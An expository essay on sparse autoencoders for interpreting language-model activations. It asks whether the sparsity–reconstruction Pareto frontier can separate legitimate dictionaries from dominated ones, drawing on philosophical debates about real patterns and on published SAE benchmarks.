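# The sparsity–reconstruction Pareto frontier as a criterion of legitimate decompositions

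## What does it mean for one sparse dictionary to dominate another?

A sparse dictionary is a set of directions that researchers use to interpret a neural network. For any one input, a few of these directions are enough to approximately rebuild the network's internal activity. Many dictionaries fit the same network, and researchers usually compare them by how few directions they use per input and how closely the rebuilt activity matches the original. One dictionary dominates another when it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. The dictionaries that no other dictionary dominates make up the Pareto frontier.

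A language model processes text in small pieces (words or parts of words). At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers called an activation for each piece. In many layers each number is the output of one neuron, but interpreting an activation neuron by neuron mostly fails. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call neurons that respond to unrelated things like this polysemantic.

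A likely cause is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, spread over many neurons. A space of 512 dimensions has at most 512 mutually perpendicular directions but vastly more that are nearly perpendicular, and the overlap does little harm as long as few features are present at once. One direction that Bricken and colleagues recovered tracks Arabic script. It has a sizeable coefficient on 27 of the layer's 512 neurons, and the neuron that correlates best with it responds to a mixture of non-English languages that includes only a little Arabic, so anyone inspecting neurons one at a time would have missed the feature.

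### How a sparse autoencoder works

Suppose an activation $x$ contains $n$ numbers. A dictionary approximates it as

$$x \approx b + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where $b$ is a fixed offset, each $d_i$ is a direction of length one, and each $f_i(x) \geq 0$ is the strength with which that direction is present. The number of directions, $m$, is the dictionary's width. It is usually much larger than $n$: for their 512-neuron layer Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with widths from 512 up to 131,072. The dictionary is sparse if, for any given $x$, nearly all the strengths are zero.

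Even with the directions in hand, someone has to work out the strengths, and that means recovering $m$ unknowns from only $n$ numbers. Sparsity is what makes this possible at all, and the exact version of the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) settles for a fast approximation. It is a small network with two halves, an encoder that computes the strengths and a decoder that rebuilds the activation from them:

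$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each latent is one entry of $f(x)$ together with the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, which is its direction in the dictionary. Training adjusts both halves over a very large sample of activations (8 billion, in the case of Bricken and colleagues) so as to minimise

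$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second term, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the strengths, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

What researchers actually want to keep small is L0, the average number of latents active per input:

$$L_0 = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{number of } i \text{ with } f_i(x) > 0\big]$$

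The count of active latents changes in whole steps, which gives training no gradient to follow, so the L1 penalty replaces it. This penalty also makes activations too small, an effect called shrinkage. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy et al., 2024) illustrates it with a single latent, a target value of 1 and $\lambda = 1$. The loss is then $(1-f)^2 + f$, where $f$ is the latent's activation. This is lowest at $f = 1/2$, so the SAE reconstructs only half of the target although it could reconstruct all of it. Much of the later work on SAE design tries to achieve sparsity without shrinkage.

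Six types of SAE come up again and again, and they keep L0 down in different ways:

- ReLU SAEs, the original kind, use the L1 penalty above; a larger $\lambda$ gives a lower L0.
- Gated SAEs, which the shrinkage paper introduced, compute separately which latents fire and how strongly, and penalise only the first of these.
- JumpReLU SAEs, due to Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, give each latent a learned threshold below which its strength becomes zero, and penalise L0 itself by way of an approximate gradient.
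- TopK SAEs keep the $k$ largest strengths for each input and zero the rest, so the loss needs no sparsity penalty; Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4.
- BatchTopK SAEs, from Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, fix only the average at $k$ across a batch of inputs, so that one input may use a single latent and another more than eighty.
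- Matryoshka SAEs, from Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, use the BatchTopK rule on language models and add a demand that the first few latents rebuild the activation unaided, then a larger group containing them, and so on up to the full width.

The Matryoshka design is the exception. Its extra requirement is meant to protect general latents from more specific ones, and its inventors accept slightly worse reconstruction in return.

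### The scores

L0 is one of the two scores. The other is reconstruction error, the mean squared distance between an activation and its rebuilt version:

$$E = \mathbb{E}_x\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$$

Raw error depends on the size of the activations, so Gao and colleagues divide it by the error from always predicting the mean activation. A normalized error of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and 1 means no better than predicting the mean.

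A small distance is no guarantee that the SAE has kept what the network needs, since a small error could fall on exactly the part of the activation that later layers depend on. Loss recovered tests this directly. The experimenter swaps each activation for its reconstruction while the network is running and measures how much worse the network gets at predicting text. If $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the network's ordinary prediction loss, $H_{\text{SAE}}$ its loss with reconstructions swapped in, and $H_0$ its loss with the activations set to zero, then

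$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{H_{\text{SAE}} - H_{\text{orig}}}{H_0 - H_{\text{orig}}}$$

With made-up losses of 3.0, 3.2 and 11.0 respectively, this comes to 1 − 0.2/8, or 97.5%.

High percentages are easy to reach with this formula, because zeroing a layer does so much damage that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. The 16-million-latent SAE of Gao and colleagues recovers 98.2% of the loss, yet GPT-4 with that SAE's reconstructions swapped in predicts text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Loss recovered is best used to rank SAEs on the same layer of the same network, and the difference between 97% and 99% may be large.

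Width is normally a design choice rather than a score, and researchers tend to hold it fixed while they compare dictionaries on other measures.

### Dominance and the frontier

Researchers have no list of a language model's true features to compare a dictionary against. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2025) gives this as the reason they optimise sparsity and fidelity as proxies. The JumpReLU paper notes that, for a given training method and width, researchers typically cannot make an SAE sparser without losing some fidelity. Training a ReLU SAE repeatedly with different values of $\lambda$ therefore traces out a curve. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta et al., 2025) plots one with L0 on the horizontal axis and error on the vertical axis, so the best results are at the lower left.

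Write each dictionary as a pair $(L_0, E)$, with lower better on both. Dictionary $P$ dominates dictionary $Q$ if

$$L_0(P) \leq L_0(Q) \quad\text{and}\quad E(P) \leq E(Q),$$

with at least one of the two inequalities strict. The strictness matters for ties, as the following example shows. The five dictionaries and their scores are invented; suppose that all five have the same width and describe the same layer.

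| Dictionary | L0 | Reconstruction error | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0.30 | undominated |
| B | 50 | 0.20 | undominated, tied with E |
| C | 100 | 0.12 | undominated |
| D | 60 | 0.25 | dominated by B and by E |
| E | 50 | 0.20 | undominated, tied with B |

B uses fewer latents than D and has a smaller error, so B dominates D. Neither A nor B dominates the other, because A is sparser and B is more accurate. The same is true of B and C, and of A and C. B and E have identical scores, so neither dominates the other. Both are on the frontier, which therefore contains four dictionaries (A, B, C and E) at three points. Despite their identical scores, B and E could have quite different directions.

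Dominance is appealing because it needs no exchange rate between the two scores. Suppose someone did fix a rate and ranked dictionaries by $E + \mu L_0$, where $\mu$ is the amount of error they would accept to save one active latent. A ranks first when $\mu$ is above about 0.0033, B and E tie for first between 0.0016 and 0.0033, and C ranks first below 0.0016. D ranks below B at every rate because B has both lower error and fewer active latents, so people who disagree about the value of sparsity can still agree to rank B above D.

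The converse doesn't quite hold. A sixth invented dictionary at (40, 0.28) would be undominated, since A has a larger error and the others have a higher L0. But it wouldn't be the best at any fixed rate, because it beats A only when $\mu$ is below 0.001 and beats B only when $\mu$ is above 0.008. Being undominated means only that no single rival at least matches the dictionary on both scores and beats it on one, which is a weaker condition than being the best choice when the two scores are traded at some constant rate.

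### The trained frontier and the attainable one

The table shows the frontier among five trained dictionaries, so it could change if someone trained another. A new dictionary at (45, 0.18), for example, would dominate B and E as well as D, although B and E themselves would not have changed. Optimisation theorists have separate terms for this kind of frontier and the frontier of everything feasible. *Efficient search strategies for constrained multiobjective blackbox optimization* (Le Digabel, Lesage-Landry and colleagues, 2025) uses "Pareto front" for the frontier of everything feasible and "Pareto front approximation" for the best points a search has found so far, which need not be optimal.

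Published SAE frontiers are approximations, and new designs have moved them. Gated SAEs reached comparable fidelity to earlier ReLU SAEs with about half as many active latents, and JumpReLU SAEs then improved on Gated ones. Training is also imperfect within a single design. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that some curves in their Gated SAE experiments were not monotonic, which they attributed to the difficulty of training SAEs.

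O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) proved in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that the standard encoder cannot always find the best strengths, even where the problem has a solution. Their theorem assumes $N$ underlying sources, of which at most $K$ are active at once (with $K$ at least 2), compressed into $M$ dimensions, where $M$ is smaller than $N$ but large enough for a good algorithm to recover the sources. An encoder made of one matrix multiplication and a simple nonlinearity must then fall short of the optimum, because its outputs before the nonlinearity occupy at most $M$ dimensions, and the nonlinearity cannot turn all of them into the correct codes in $N$ dimensions. This shortfall is called the amortisation gap. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), it closes only if the encoder is expressive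 enough, and trained well enough, to return an optimal code for every activation.

L0 and reconstruction error depend on both the encoder and the dictionary, so the scores can change while the dictionary stays the same. For example, one remedy that O'Neill and colleagues tested keeps the SAE's directions, discards the encoder, and solves for the strengths afresh for each input. D might therefore be dominated in the table because its directions are poor, or because a weak encoder uses good directions badly, and we cannot tell which from the two scores alone.

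A stronger encoder is not obviously better for interpretation, though. Bricken and colleagues chose a simple one partly because they worried that a more powerful method might extract features that are present in the activations but that the network itself cannot read. If they are right, the frontier that matters for interpretation is the best that a simple encoder can reach, which may fall some way short of the mathematical optimum.

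The attainable frontier also needs a limit on dictionary width. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary with an L0 of 1 could reconstruct perfectly by having a direction for every possible activation, but would be structureless and uninteresting. Karvonen and colleagues give the same warning. Without a limit on width, that dictionary would dominate every SAE trained so far. A claim that a dictionary is dominated therefore needs to specify the rival dictionaries, their width, and their kind of encoder.

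### The frontier criterion

As defined so far, dominance is a relation between pairs of numbers. The frontier criterion combines two proposed claims about what dominance means for interpretation.

The plurality claim: every undominated dictionary is a genuine alternative perspective on the network.

The exclusion claim: every dominated dictionary is simply worse, and researchers can dismiss it.

In the invented example, the plurality claim means that A, B, C and E, including the tied pair, have equal standing as descriptions of the same layer. The exclusion claim rules out D. The definition of dominance establishes only that D does worse on two chosen scores, so both claims need a further, philosophical argument. Neither claim implies the other. Someone could reject D and still suspect that A is too sparse to be faithful to anything in the network. Someone could also accept all four frontier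 dictionaries but want to keep D, because its directions might be the right ones.

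## Why might an undominated dictionary count as a legitimate perspective?

No philosopher or interpretability researcher seems to have proposed the frontier criterion in exactly these terms. It draws on a philosophical debate about what makes a pattern in data real, and on SAE researchers' practice of presenting a new design as progress when it moves the frontier. That practice shows only that the frontier is a convenient way to compare designs, so any reason to treat the dictionaries on it as perspectives on a network has to come from the philosophy.

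### Dennett's bar codes

The debate goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who asked in *Real Patterns* (1991) in what sense beliefs are real if they aren't objects in the brain alongside cells and blood vessels. He took beliefs to be patterns in what people do, so he needed a test for whether a pattern is real, and he developed one using pictures made of dots.

A program prints ten rows of ninety dots, alternating ten black and ten white, to make five black bars. Dennett shows six frames printed this way, A to F, with different amounts of random noise corrupting the dots. The bars are almost perfect in frame D. In frame F, nobody could tell the dots from random ones, although the same program printed them.

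Sending a frame as a bit map, dot by dot, takes 900 bits, one per dot. On Dennett's test, a pattern exists in the frame if some description of the frame is shorter than the bit map, whether or not anyone has found that description. For frame D, the sender can state the bar rule and list the few dots that break it. In frame F, so many dots break the rule that this kind of description is no shorter than the bit map.

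Information theory puts numbers on this. If a fraction $p$ of the dots break the rule, the best code for identifying them needs about

$$900 \times H(p) \text{ bits, where } H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

That comes to 73 bits when 1% of the dots are exceptions, 730 bits at 25%, and the full 900 at 50%. The sender also needs a few bits to state the rule, so at 50% the description is slightly longer than the bit map.

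Dennett then imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple rule and allows for many errors. Brown has found some regularity in what Jones treats as noise, and uses a more complicated rule that errs only 5% of the time. Brown says Jones's pattern is a mere appearance. Jones answers that Brown has to work very hard for each prediction, and that the simple rule is making just as much money.

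Suppose (the figures are invented, apart from the 5%) that Jones's rule takes 50 bits to state and is wrong about 25% of the dots in a frame. Correcting those errors takes 730 bits, so the complete description is 50 + 730 = 780 bits. Brown's rule is wrong about 5% of the dots, which takes 258 bits to correct. If the rule takes 400 bits to state, the total is 658 bits, and if it takes 600, the total is 858. All three totals are below 900, so both patterns pass the test either way, but Brown's description is shorter than Jones's in the first case and longer in the second. For an exact copy of the frame, a longer rule and more errors trade off at a fixed rate, because both add bits to the description.

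Jones and Brown accept inexact copies. How much an error matters to them depends on the stakes, and how much a complicated rule burdens them depends on the time and effort they can spare. Dennett thinks this trade-off between accuracy and simplicity is everywhere in nature and in science, where engineers use Newton's mechanics instead of Einstein's. He later gives Jones and Brown rival accounts of what a woman called Ella believes. The accounts mostly agree but sometimes yield different predictions, even about whether she will kill herself, and each is right on some of the occasions where the other is wrong. Dennett concludes that there could be "two different, but equally real, patterns" in the same data, and that the observer chooses between them on pragmatic grounds.

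This is the best available support for the plurality claim, but it doesn't support the exclusion claim. Dennett notes that some descriptions will be more efficient than others, then immediately counts any description that improves on the bit map as describing a real pattern. A third bettor whose rule was longer and less accurate than Brown's would still have found a real pattern, provided the rule improved on the bit map.

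### From dots to latents

A dictionary is a scheme for describing many activations, so its counterpart in Dennett's story is a bettor's rule. Jones's rule resembles dictionary A in the earlier invented example, which is sparse but inaccurate, and Brown's resembles dictionary C. Jones and Brown earn their money by betting on dots they haven't yet seen. The nearest equivalent for an SAE is low error on fresh text. This is easy to check, but it shows only that the dictionary describes activations well, not that it predicts what the network will do with them.

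The weak point in the comparison is L0, which counts active latents rather than measuring description length. To transmit an activation, a sender must specify which latents fired and give each one's strength to some chosen precision. Identifying one latent takes 14 bits in a dictionary of width 16,384 and 17 bits in one of width 131,072. Two dictionaries with the same L0 can therefore yield descriptions of quite different lengths.

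In a footnote, Dennett considers an extreme case of this, in which each frame gets a proper name and the whole message is "F". The message looks very short, but a general system would need a name for every possible frame of 900 dots, and the longest of those names would be as long as the bit map. The infinitely wide dictionary with an L0 of 1 looks sparse for the same reason, because L0 leaves out the length of the name. Description length would include it, so a separate limit on width would be unnecessary.

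Dennett's test also has an absolute threshold, which the frontier lacks. A dictionary whose latents never fire always outputs the mean activation. Its L0 is 0, and nothing can dominate it, because any dictionary with a lower error has to use some latents. At the other end, a dictionary with two latents for each number in the activation, one for values above the offset and one for values below, reconstructs every activation exactly, so no SAE with any error can dominate it. Yet it only lists the network's own coordinates, the neuron-by-neuron description that researchers built SAEs to avoid.

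Both dictionaries are undominated, so the plurality claim in its current form would count both as genuine perspectives. Dennett's threshold excludes them, because the first explains essentially nothing and the second is equivalent to the bit map. A defender of the plurality claim should probably also require an undominated dictionary to describe the activations more briefly than a plain list of numbers would at the same accuracy.

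Even that would not show that compression is enough to make a pattern real. In *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022), the philosopher Tyler Millhouse argues that data scientists' practice complicates Dennett's treatment of high-level models as compressed versions of fine-grained data, and that this weakens the traditional justification for real patterns.

### When one pattern makes another redundant

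The natural source for the exclusion claim is a stricter test that the philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross proposed in *Every Thing Must Go* (2007). According to McAllister (2026) in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, they wanted to avoid two results that Dennett seemed to allow: an explosion in the number of real patterns, and a reality that varies with the observer's tolerance for noise. The second is roughly what the plurality claim asserts. The frontier criterion therefore combines Dennett's plurality with a strictness that Ladyman and Ross introduced partly to limit it, and it isn't obvious that the two are compatible.

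Ladyman and Ross set two conditions for a real pattern. The first is that it must be projectible, which means that it supports calculations about cases not yet observed. The second relies on logical depth, the number of steps it takes to compute something from its shortest program. The pattern must carry information about some target at a lower logical depth than the target's bit map, and no physically possible device must already be able to project that target from another real pattern of lower logical depth than this one.

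"Cheaper" here means taking fewer computing steps, not having fewer parts in the description. The test doesn't treat accuracy as a second score that someone could trade away.

Philosophers also disagree about how much the redundancy clause excludes. McAllister reads it as leaving at most one real pattern in any dataset, since the more economical of any two encodings disqualifies the other. He objects that Ladyman and Ross give no reason to expect only one. Suñé and Martínez, in *Real patterns and indispensability*, read the clause as excluding little, because a rival displaces a pattern only if it is enough to reconstruct the target completely, and simple rivals rarely are.

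Suñé and Martínez show this with a constructed target, which consists of three random 200-megabyte blocks of data, X, Y and Z, chained together, with the whole chain repeated once. X is a real pattern in the target because it occurs twice. But X with 200 megabytes of irrelevant noise attached also passes the test, because it carries as much information about the target as X does and nothing simpler can reconstruct the target in full. The plurality claim is false from the start if McAllister is right, and the clause excludes very little if Suñé and Martínez are right, so the frontier criterion needs something in between.

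Suñé and Martínez offer a repair, and it is more useful here than the original. Write $K(T \mid P)$ for the length of the shortest program that outputs the target $T$ when it has $P$ as an input, and $K(P)$ for the length of the shortest program that outputs $P$ itself. A pattern $Q$ is dispensable if there is another pattern $P$ such that

$$K(T \mid P, Q) = K(T \mid P) \quad\text{and}\quad K(P) < K(Q)$$

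In other words, $P$ is simpler, and once you have $P$, adding $Q$ saves nothing. Suñé and Martínez stress that the first condition concerns which information the patterns carry, not how much.

Dominance compares only amounts, so one candidate can dominate another without capturing the same part of the target. We can show this by adapting their example. Let $Q$ be half of block X with 50 megabytes of noise attached, so that it is 150 megabytes long and saves 100 megabytes in describing the target. Let $P$ be a 120-megabyte stretch of block Y, which saves 120 megabytes. $P$ is simpler and more informative than $Q$, so it dominates $Q$. But $P$ contains nothing about X, and anyone who discards $Q$ in favour of $P$ loses that part of the target. $Q$ does become dispensable if we have the same half of X without the noise.

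The same could be true of dictionaries. B dominates D in the invented table, but D may contain directions that B lacks. If so, the sensible response to D's poor scores is to clean D up, perhaps with a better encoder, rather than replace it with B. The redundancy argument supports the exclusion claim only if the dominating dictionary also contains everything worth keeping in the dominated one, and we can't tell whether it does from sparsity and reconstruction scores alone.

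### The cost of interpretation

Millhouse's further condition on real patterns concerns the interpretation an observer must supply. According to the Santa Fe Institute's summary of *Really Real Patterns* (2021), the more complex the interpretation a pattern requires, the less real the pattern is likely to be. In one cautionary case, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and obtained a signal that correlated with taking another's social perspective. The measurements were compressible enough, but the problem was the interpretation needed to read them as brain activity.

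SAEs require interpretation at two stages. The encoder turns an activation into latent strengths, and a person or another model then works out what each latent responds to. Neither L0 nor reconstruction error measures how difficult either stage is. Dictionaries B and E have identical scores, but a short phrase might describe most of B's latents while E's need long descriptions full of exceptions. On Millhouse's proposal, B would then have the better claim to reality, although the frontier criterion gives them equal standing.

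The proposal also somewhat supports Bricken and colleagues' preference for a simple encoder, since a harder search for the best strengths adds interpretive work.

### Perspectives and a filter for them

The plurality claim concerns perspectives as well as patterns, so perspectival realism is also relevant. Perspectival realists, such as Ronald Giere and Michela Massimi, hold that scientific knowledge always comes from a historically and culturally situated point of view but is still knowledge of a world that exists independently of us. An example from Ladyman's *Patterns All The Way Up* fits this view well, although he uses it for a different purpose. Physicists can model an iron bar as continuous matter or as a lattice of atoms, and they continue to use both models even though matter is continuous in only one of them.

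Critics reply that such a view accepts almost any description. They ask what could make a description bad if every description is from some perspective. According to Creţu's *Natural Kinds as Real Patterns*, perspectival realists have argued at length for the perspectival half of their position but left the realist half largely unsupported.

McAllister presses the corresponding point about patterns as far as it will go. Any dataset is the sum of any pattern you like and a remainder, because the remainder is whatever is left after subtracting the pattern. This holds for SAEs to the letter:

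$$x = \hat{x} + (x - \hat{x})$$

The equation holds for both a carefully trained dictionary and one made of random directions. McAllister argues that no test, including compression, separates patterns that correspond to structures in the world from patterns that don't, and concludes that all patterns have an equal claim.

The frontier looks like a promising filter at this point. It doesn't require a view from nowhere, because it leaves room for people to weigh sparsity against accuracy differently. But it still rules out dictionary D, and it would rule out a random dictionary too. A perspectival realist could say that a legitimate perspective is one that somebody could choose without passing up an improvement in both sparsity and accuracy. This criterion would permit many perspectives while ruling out most of the candidates.

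McAllister would probably not accept this. McAllister requires that a test of reality not depend on the preferences of the people applying it. Dominance removes the need to choose an exchange rate between the two scores, but somebody still chose the scores. McAllister also describes a pattern that has a real cause and compresses one dataset best. When an experimenter changes the other causes at work, a bogus pattern compresses the new dataset better, though the first pattern still has its cause. Something similar could happen to an SAE. A different mix of training text changes how often the network's features occur together, so a direction that improved the tradeoff between sparsity and reconstruction on the old text may not do so on the new text, even though the network is unchanged.

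How damaging this is depends on whether the frontier is meant to settle legitimacy by itself. Andersen (2024) argues in *Pattern Ontologies At Work* that critics who invent perverse patterns misunderstand the purpose of a definition of patterns, because the bare definition was never supposed to settle which substantive examples count. The frontier could likewise serve as a first screen, followed by further judgement about the dictionaries that pass. That seems defensible, but it is much weaker than the plurality claim that every dictionary that passes is legitimate.

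Creţu proposes a more demanding remedy. Scientists first authenticate a phenomenon, by establishing that it is genuine and not an error or a freak result, and only then develop perspectives on its nature. Physicists authenticated the positron independently of any particular theory of what it was, and they kept it when they later abandoned the theory that positrons were holes. The frontier criterion has no equivalent of authentication. Two SAEs on the frontier both describe the same activations, but it takes separate evidence to show that a given latent in either one picks out something in the network that doesn't depend on the choice of dictionary.

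The philosopher Quentin Ruyant distinguishes norms of relevance, which concern what a representation should include for the purpose at hand, from norms of accuracy, which concern whether it fits its target. On the most favourable reading, the choice between dictionaries on the frontier is a matter of relevance, so someone who wants a quick overview chooses A and someone who wants detail chooses C. Distance behind the frontier is then a matter of accuracy, because D fits the activations less well than a dictionary that uses fewer latents. This would explain why the criterion accepts different dictionaries on the frontier but rejects those behind it.

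The division is less clear than that, because someone has to decide which errors are relevant. One dictionary could do worse than another on mean squared distance but better on loss recovered, and accuracy alone doesn't determine which measure to use.

### What the criterion assumes

Put together, the argument for the frontier criterion appears to need at least four premises, beyond the minimum threshold taken from Dennett.

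1. Sparsity and reconstruction error capture what matters in a description of a network. L0 stands in for ease of understanding, but the two scores omit the cost of interpretation that concerns Millhouse. Ladyman adds a more general worry. Real objects in science show up in several independent kinds of measurement, as atoms did when quite different methods gave the same value for Avogadro's number. Both SAE scores come from the same activations, so they provide hardly any of this cross-checking.

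2. The comparison is fair: the dictionaries had encoders and training of similar quality, and each of them faced serious rivals.

3. Different points on the frontier show different things. McAllister has an encouraging example from oceanography. The crudest description of the sea's surface is an ellipsoid, about twenty kilometres higher at the equator than at the poles, and it reflects the Earth's rotation. Finer descriptions include hills and valleys due to uneven gravity, which put the sea around Iceland some 150 metres above the sea around Sri Lanka, and then small regional differences due to tides, winds and currents. Each level of detail has its own cause. But two descriptions can also differ as Fahrenheit and Celsius do, which is how the philosopher Donald Davidson saw rival interpretations of a person. Researchers have found that SAEs yield no canonical set of units, and this finding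 is compatible with either picture.

4. A dictionary that dominates another also contains what was worth keeping in it. The repaired redundancy test demands this, and toy models with a known answer offer a way to check it.

The plurality claim depends mainly on the first and third premises, and the exclusion claim on the first, second and fourth. All four premises are partly empirical. They are unlikely to hold for every layer, width and type of SAE, so it is probably more useful to ask how often and how badly they fail.

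### How realists and instrumentalists respond

A realist about features will say that the network represents a definite set of things, and that a dictionary is right or wrong depending on whether it recovers them. Dennett attributes a similar view about beliefs to the philosopher Jerry Fodor. On Fodor's view, we learn about reality from the pattern in people's behaviour only if there is a cleaner version of it in the brain, just as there is a perfect bar rule in the program behind the noisy frames. Someone who could read the program would not care whether Jones or Brown was making more money. For this kind of realist, the frontier is at best a list of candidates, and it might not include the correct dictionary.

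Dennett replies that a visible order needn't have a tidy source. He shows a second set of frames made by an almost opposite process, in which dots cluster loosely around five positions and repeated majority votes among neighbouring dots sharpen the clusters into something like bars. The process has no rule for making bars, yet "bar code" remains a sensible way to organise the data. If networks are like this, with no exact list of features behind the activations, the realist is waiting for an answer that doesn't exist. The reply shows only that this is possible, and whether any actual network is like the first set of frames or the second remains open. A realist can also fairly point out that researchers have much better access to a network's workings than anyone has to a brain's.

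An instrumentalist will ask only which dictionaries are useful, not which are "genuine". Dennett declined to say whether his view was realism or instrumentalism. Millhouse resists the idea that scientific models are merely useful fictions, and says in an interview for the University of Arizona College of Information Science's *Real Patterns in Science and Nature* (2026) that information theory can help explain how idealised models tell us about reality.

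An instrumentalist can easily accept the plurality claim, since different users want different amounts of detail, but will find the exclusion claim much harder to defend. Usefulness depends on the task, and few tasks consist of reconstructing activations from as few latents as possible. A researcher looking for a particular feature may find a clean latent for it only in D, which makes D the better tool for that researcher despite its scores.

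## Does dominance depend on what is compared and how it is measured?

The five invented dictionaries had the same width and described the same layer, which made them easy to compare. With real SAEs, researchers have to decide what to hold fixed, and some of those decisions change which dictionaries are dominated.

### How researchers draw a frontier

Researchers pick a network and a layer, fix the SAE width and the training text, and train one SAE at each of several sparsity settings. They measure L0 and reconstruction error on fresh text and join the results into a curve. Then they do the same for each other SAE design and see which curve is lower.

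In 2024, Gao and colleagues compared four designs this way at a width of 32,768. TopK had a better curve than ReLU and a ReLU variant called ProLU, and was about level with Gated. TopK also makes the procedure easier, because the experimenter sets L0 directly. With a sparsity penalty, it is hard to predict what L0 a given $\lambda$ will produce, so Gao and colleagues estimated some of the other designs' errors by interpolating between the SAEs they had trained. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) instead uses a controller that adjusts the penalty during training until L0 reaches a target.

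Small mismatches in L0 can keep one SAE from dominating another, even when it reconstructs activations much better. *ClasSAE* (2026) compares five designs at a target L0 of about 380. Its ReLU SAE ended up at 346 and explains 89.9% of the variance in the activations (explained variance is one minus the normalized error). The JumpReLU SAE explains 98.6% at an L0 of 383. Few people would prefer the ReLU SAE, yet it is undominated because it has the lowest L0 of the five. Under strict dominance, the only design that dominates another is TopK, which explains 97.0% at 380, compared with 96.8% at 381 for Matryoshka.

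This is why researchers usually compare curves. When they say that one design dominates another, they mean it would have lower error at any L0, including values at which nobody has trained an SAE.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained JumpReLU SAEs on the Qwen3 family of language models. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, they covered every layer, using 5 billion tokens of educational web text, widths of about 16,000 and 65,000, and target L0s of 80 and 160, so each sparsity–reconstruction curve has only two points. Averaged over layers, going from 80 to 160 active latents hardly changes the explained variance, but it generally brings the network's predictions closer to the originals.

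### Adding and removing rivals

New dictionaries can dominate older ones that were on the frontier, as Gated and JumpReLU SAEs did. More recently, *Aligned Training* (2026) reported better sparsity–reconstruction curves than standard training for ReLU SAEs on two language models, at widths of 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 and at every sparsity level tested.

A new rival cannot make a dominated dictionary undominated. If B dominates D, it still does after someone trains a sixth dictionary, whatever the new dictionary's scores. The exclusion claim is therefore fairly safe against new arrivals, although someone can always protect D by leaving B out of the comparison. The plurality claim is much more vulnerable to new arrivals, because a dictionary it counts as a genuine perspective becomes simply worse under the exclusion claim once a new rival dominates it.

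### Width

The clearest published reversal of dominance is due to width. *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (Mudide, Engels and colleagues, 2024) describes Switch SAEs, which combine several small "expert" SAEs with a router that sends each activation to just one of them. Because the other experts don't run, a Switch SAE can have many more latents than a TopK SAE for the same computation per activation.

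"Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders" compared Switch and TopK SAEs on GPT-2 small, and which did better depended on whether they were matched on computation or width. In the first comparison, which matched computation, the TopK SAE and each Switch expert had 24,576 latents, for a Switch total of up to 196,608. Switch dominated TopK. The second comparison matched width by dividing 24,576 latents among the experts, and Switch did consistently worse than TopK. Duplication is probably part of the reason. Several experts may need the same direction, and 5 to 10% of the Switch SAEs' directions had a near copy elsewhere in the dictionary, while no TopK directions did.

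If dictionary width is unlimited, the frontier stops being informative. Gao and colleagues' infinitely wide dictionary has a direction aligned with each activation, so it achieves an L0 of 1 and an error of 0. It therefore dominates every dictionary that uses more than one latent on average. The only other dictionaries on the frontier use less than one latent on average, so they leave some inputs with no active latent.

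The winning lookup table explains nothing, because knowing which latent fired only identifies the input activation. Unrelated activations share no parts, so nobody could learn about one by studying another. The exclusion claim would still reject every useful SAE in favour of this table.

Trained SAEs are far from this limit, and the full collapse is a logical possibility that no one has observed. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to their GPT-4 SAEs that gives normalized error as a function of width and L0. Extrapolated to an L0 of 1, it gives an error of about 0.75 for a million latents and 0.65 for a trillion. For a million latents with an L0 of 32, it gives about 0.36, so the trillion-latent dictionary with an L0 of 1 would not dominate this smaller one.

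A milder version of the problem arises at ordinary sizes. At an L0 of 32, the error given by the same formula falls from 0.36 to 0.30 as the width grows from 1 million to 16 million latents. Without a limit on width, wider SAEs therefore tend to dominate narrower ones and make up the frontier. Gao and colleagues themselves call comparisons of error across widths unfair, because a wider dictionary makes low error easier to achieve.

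Extra latents might also improve the scores without capturing any more features. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained small SAEs on points around a circle, which represents a single feature that varies in two dimensions. Adding latents kept lowering the training loss because each latent could cover a shorter arc of the circle. In a simulation where one common feature behaved like this, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs do the same. When the points in their toy data also varied in distance from the centre, the benefit of extra latents levelled off early.

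The usual remedy is to fix the width. A dictionary with 16,384 directions can't include the direction of every activation, so it has a substantial error at an L0 of 1, and using more latents reduces that error. But any finding of dominance then holds only at that width, and SAEs of the same width don't always use the same number of latents. In *ClasSAE*'s comparison, 71% of the BatchTopK SAE's latents fired at least once on the test data, against 38% of the Matryoshka SAE's.

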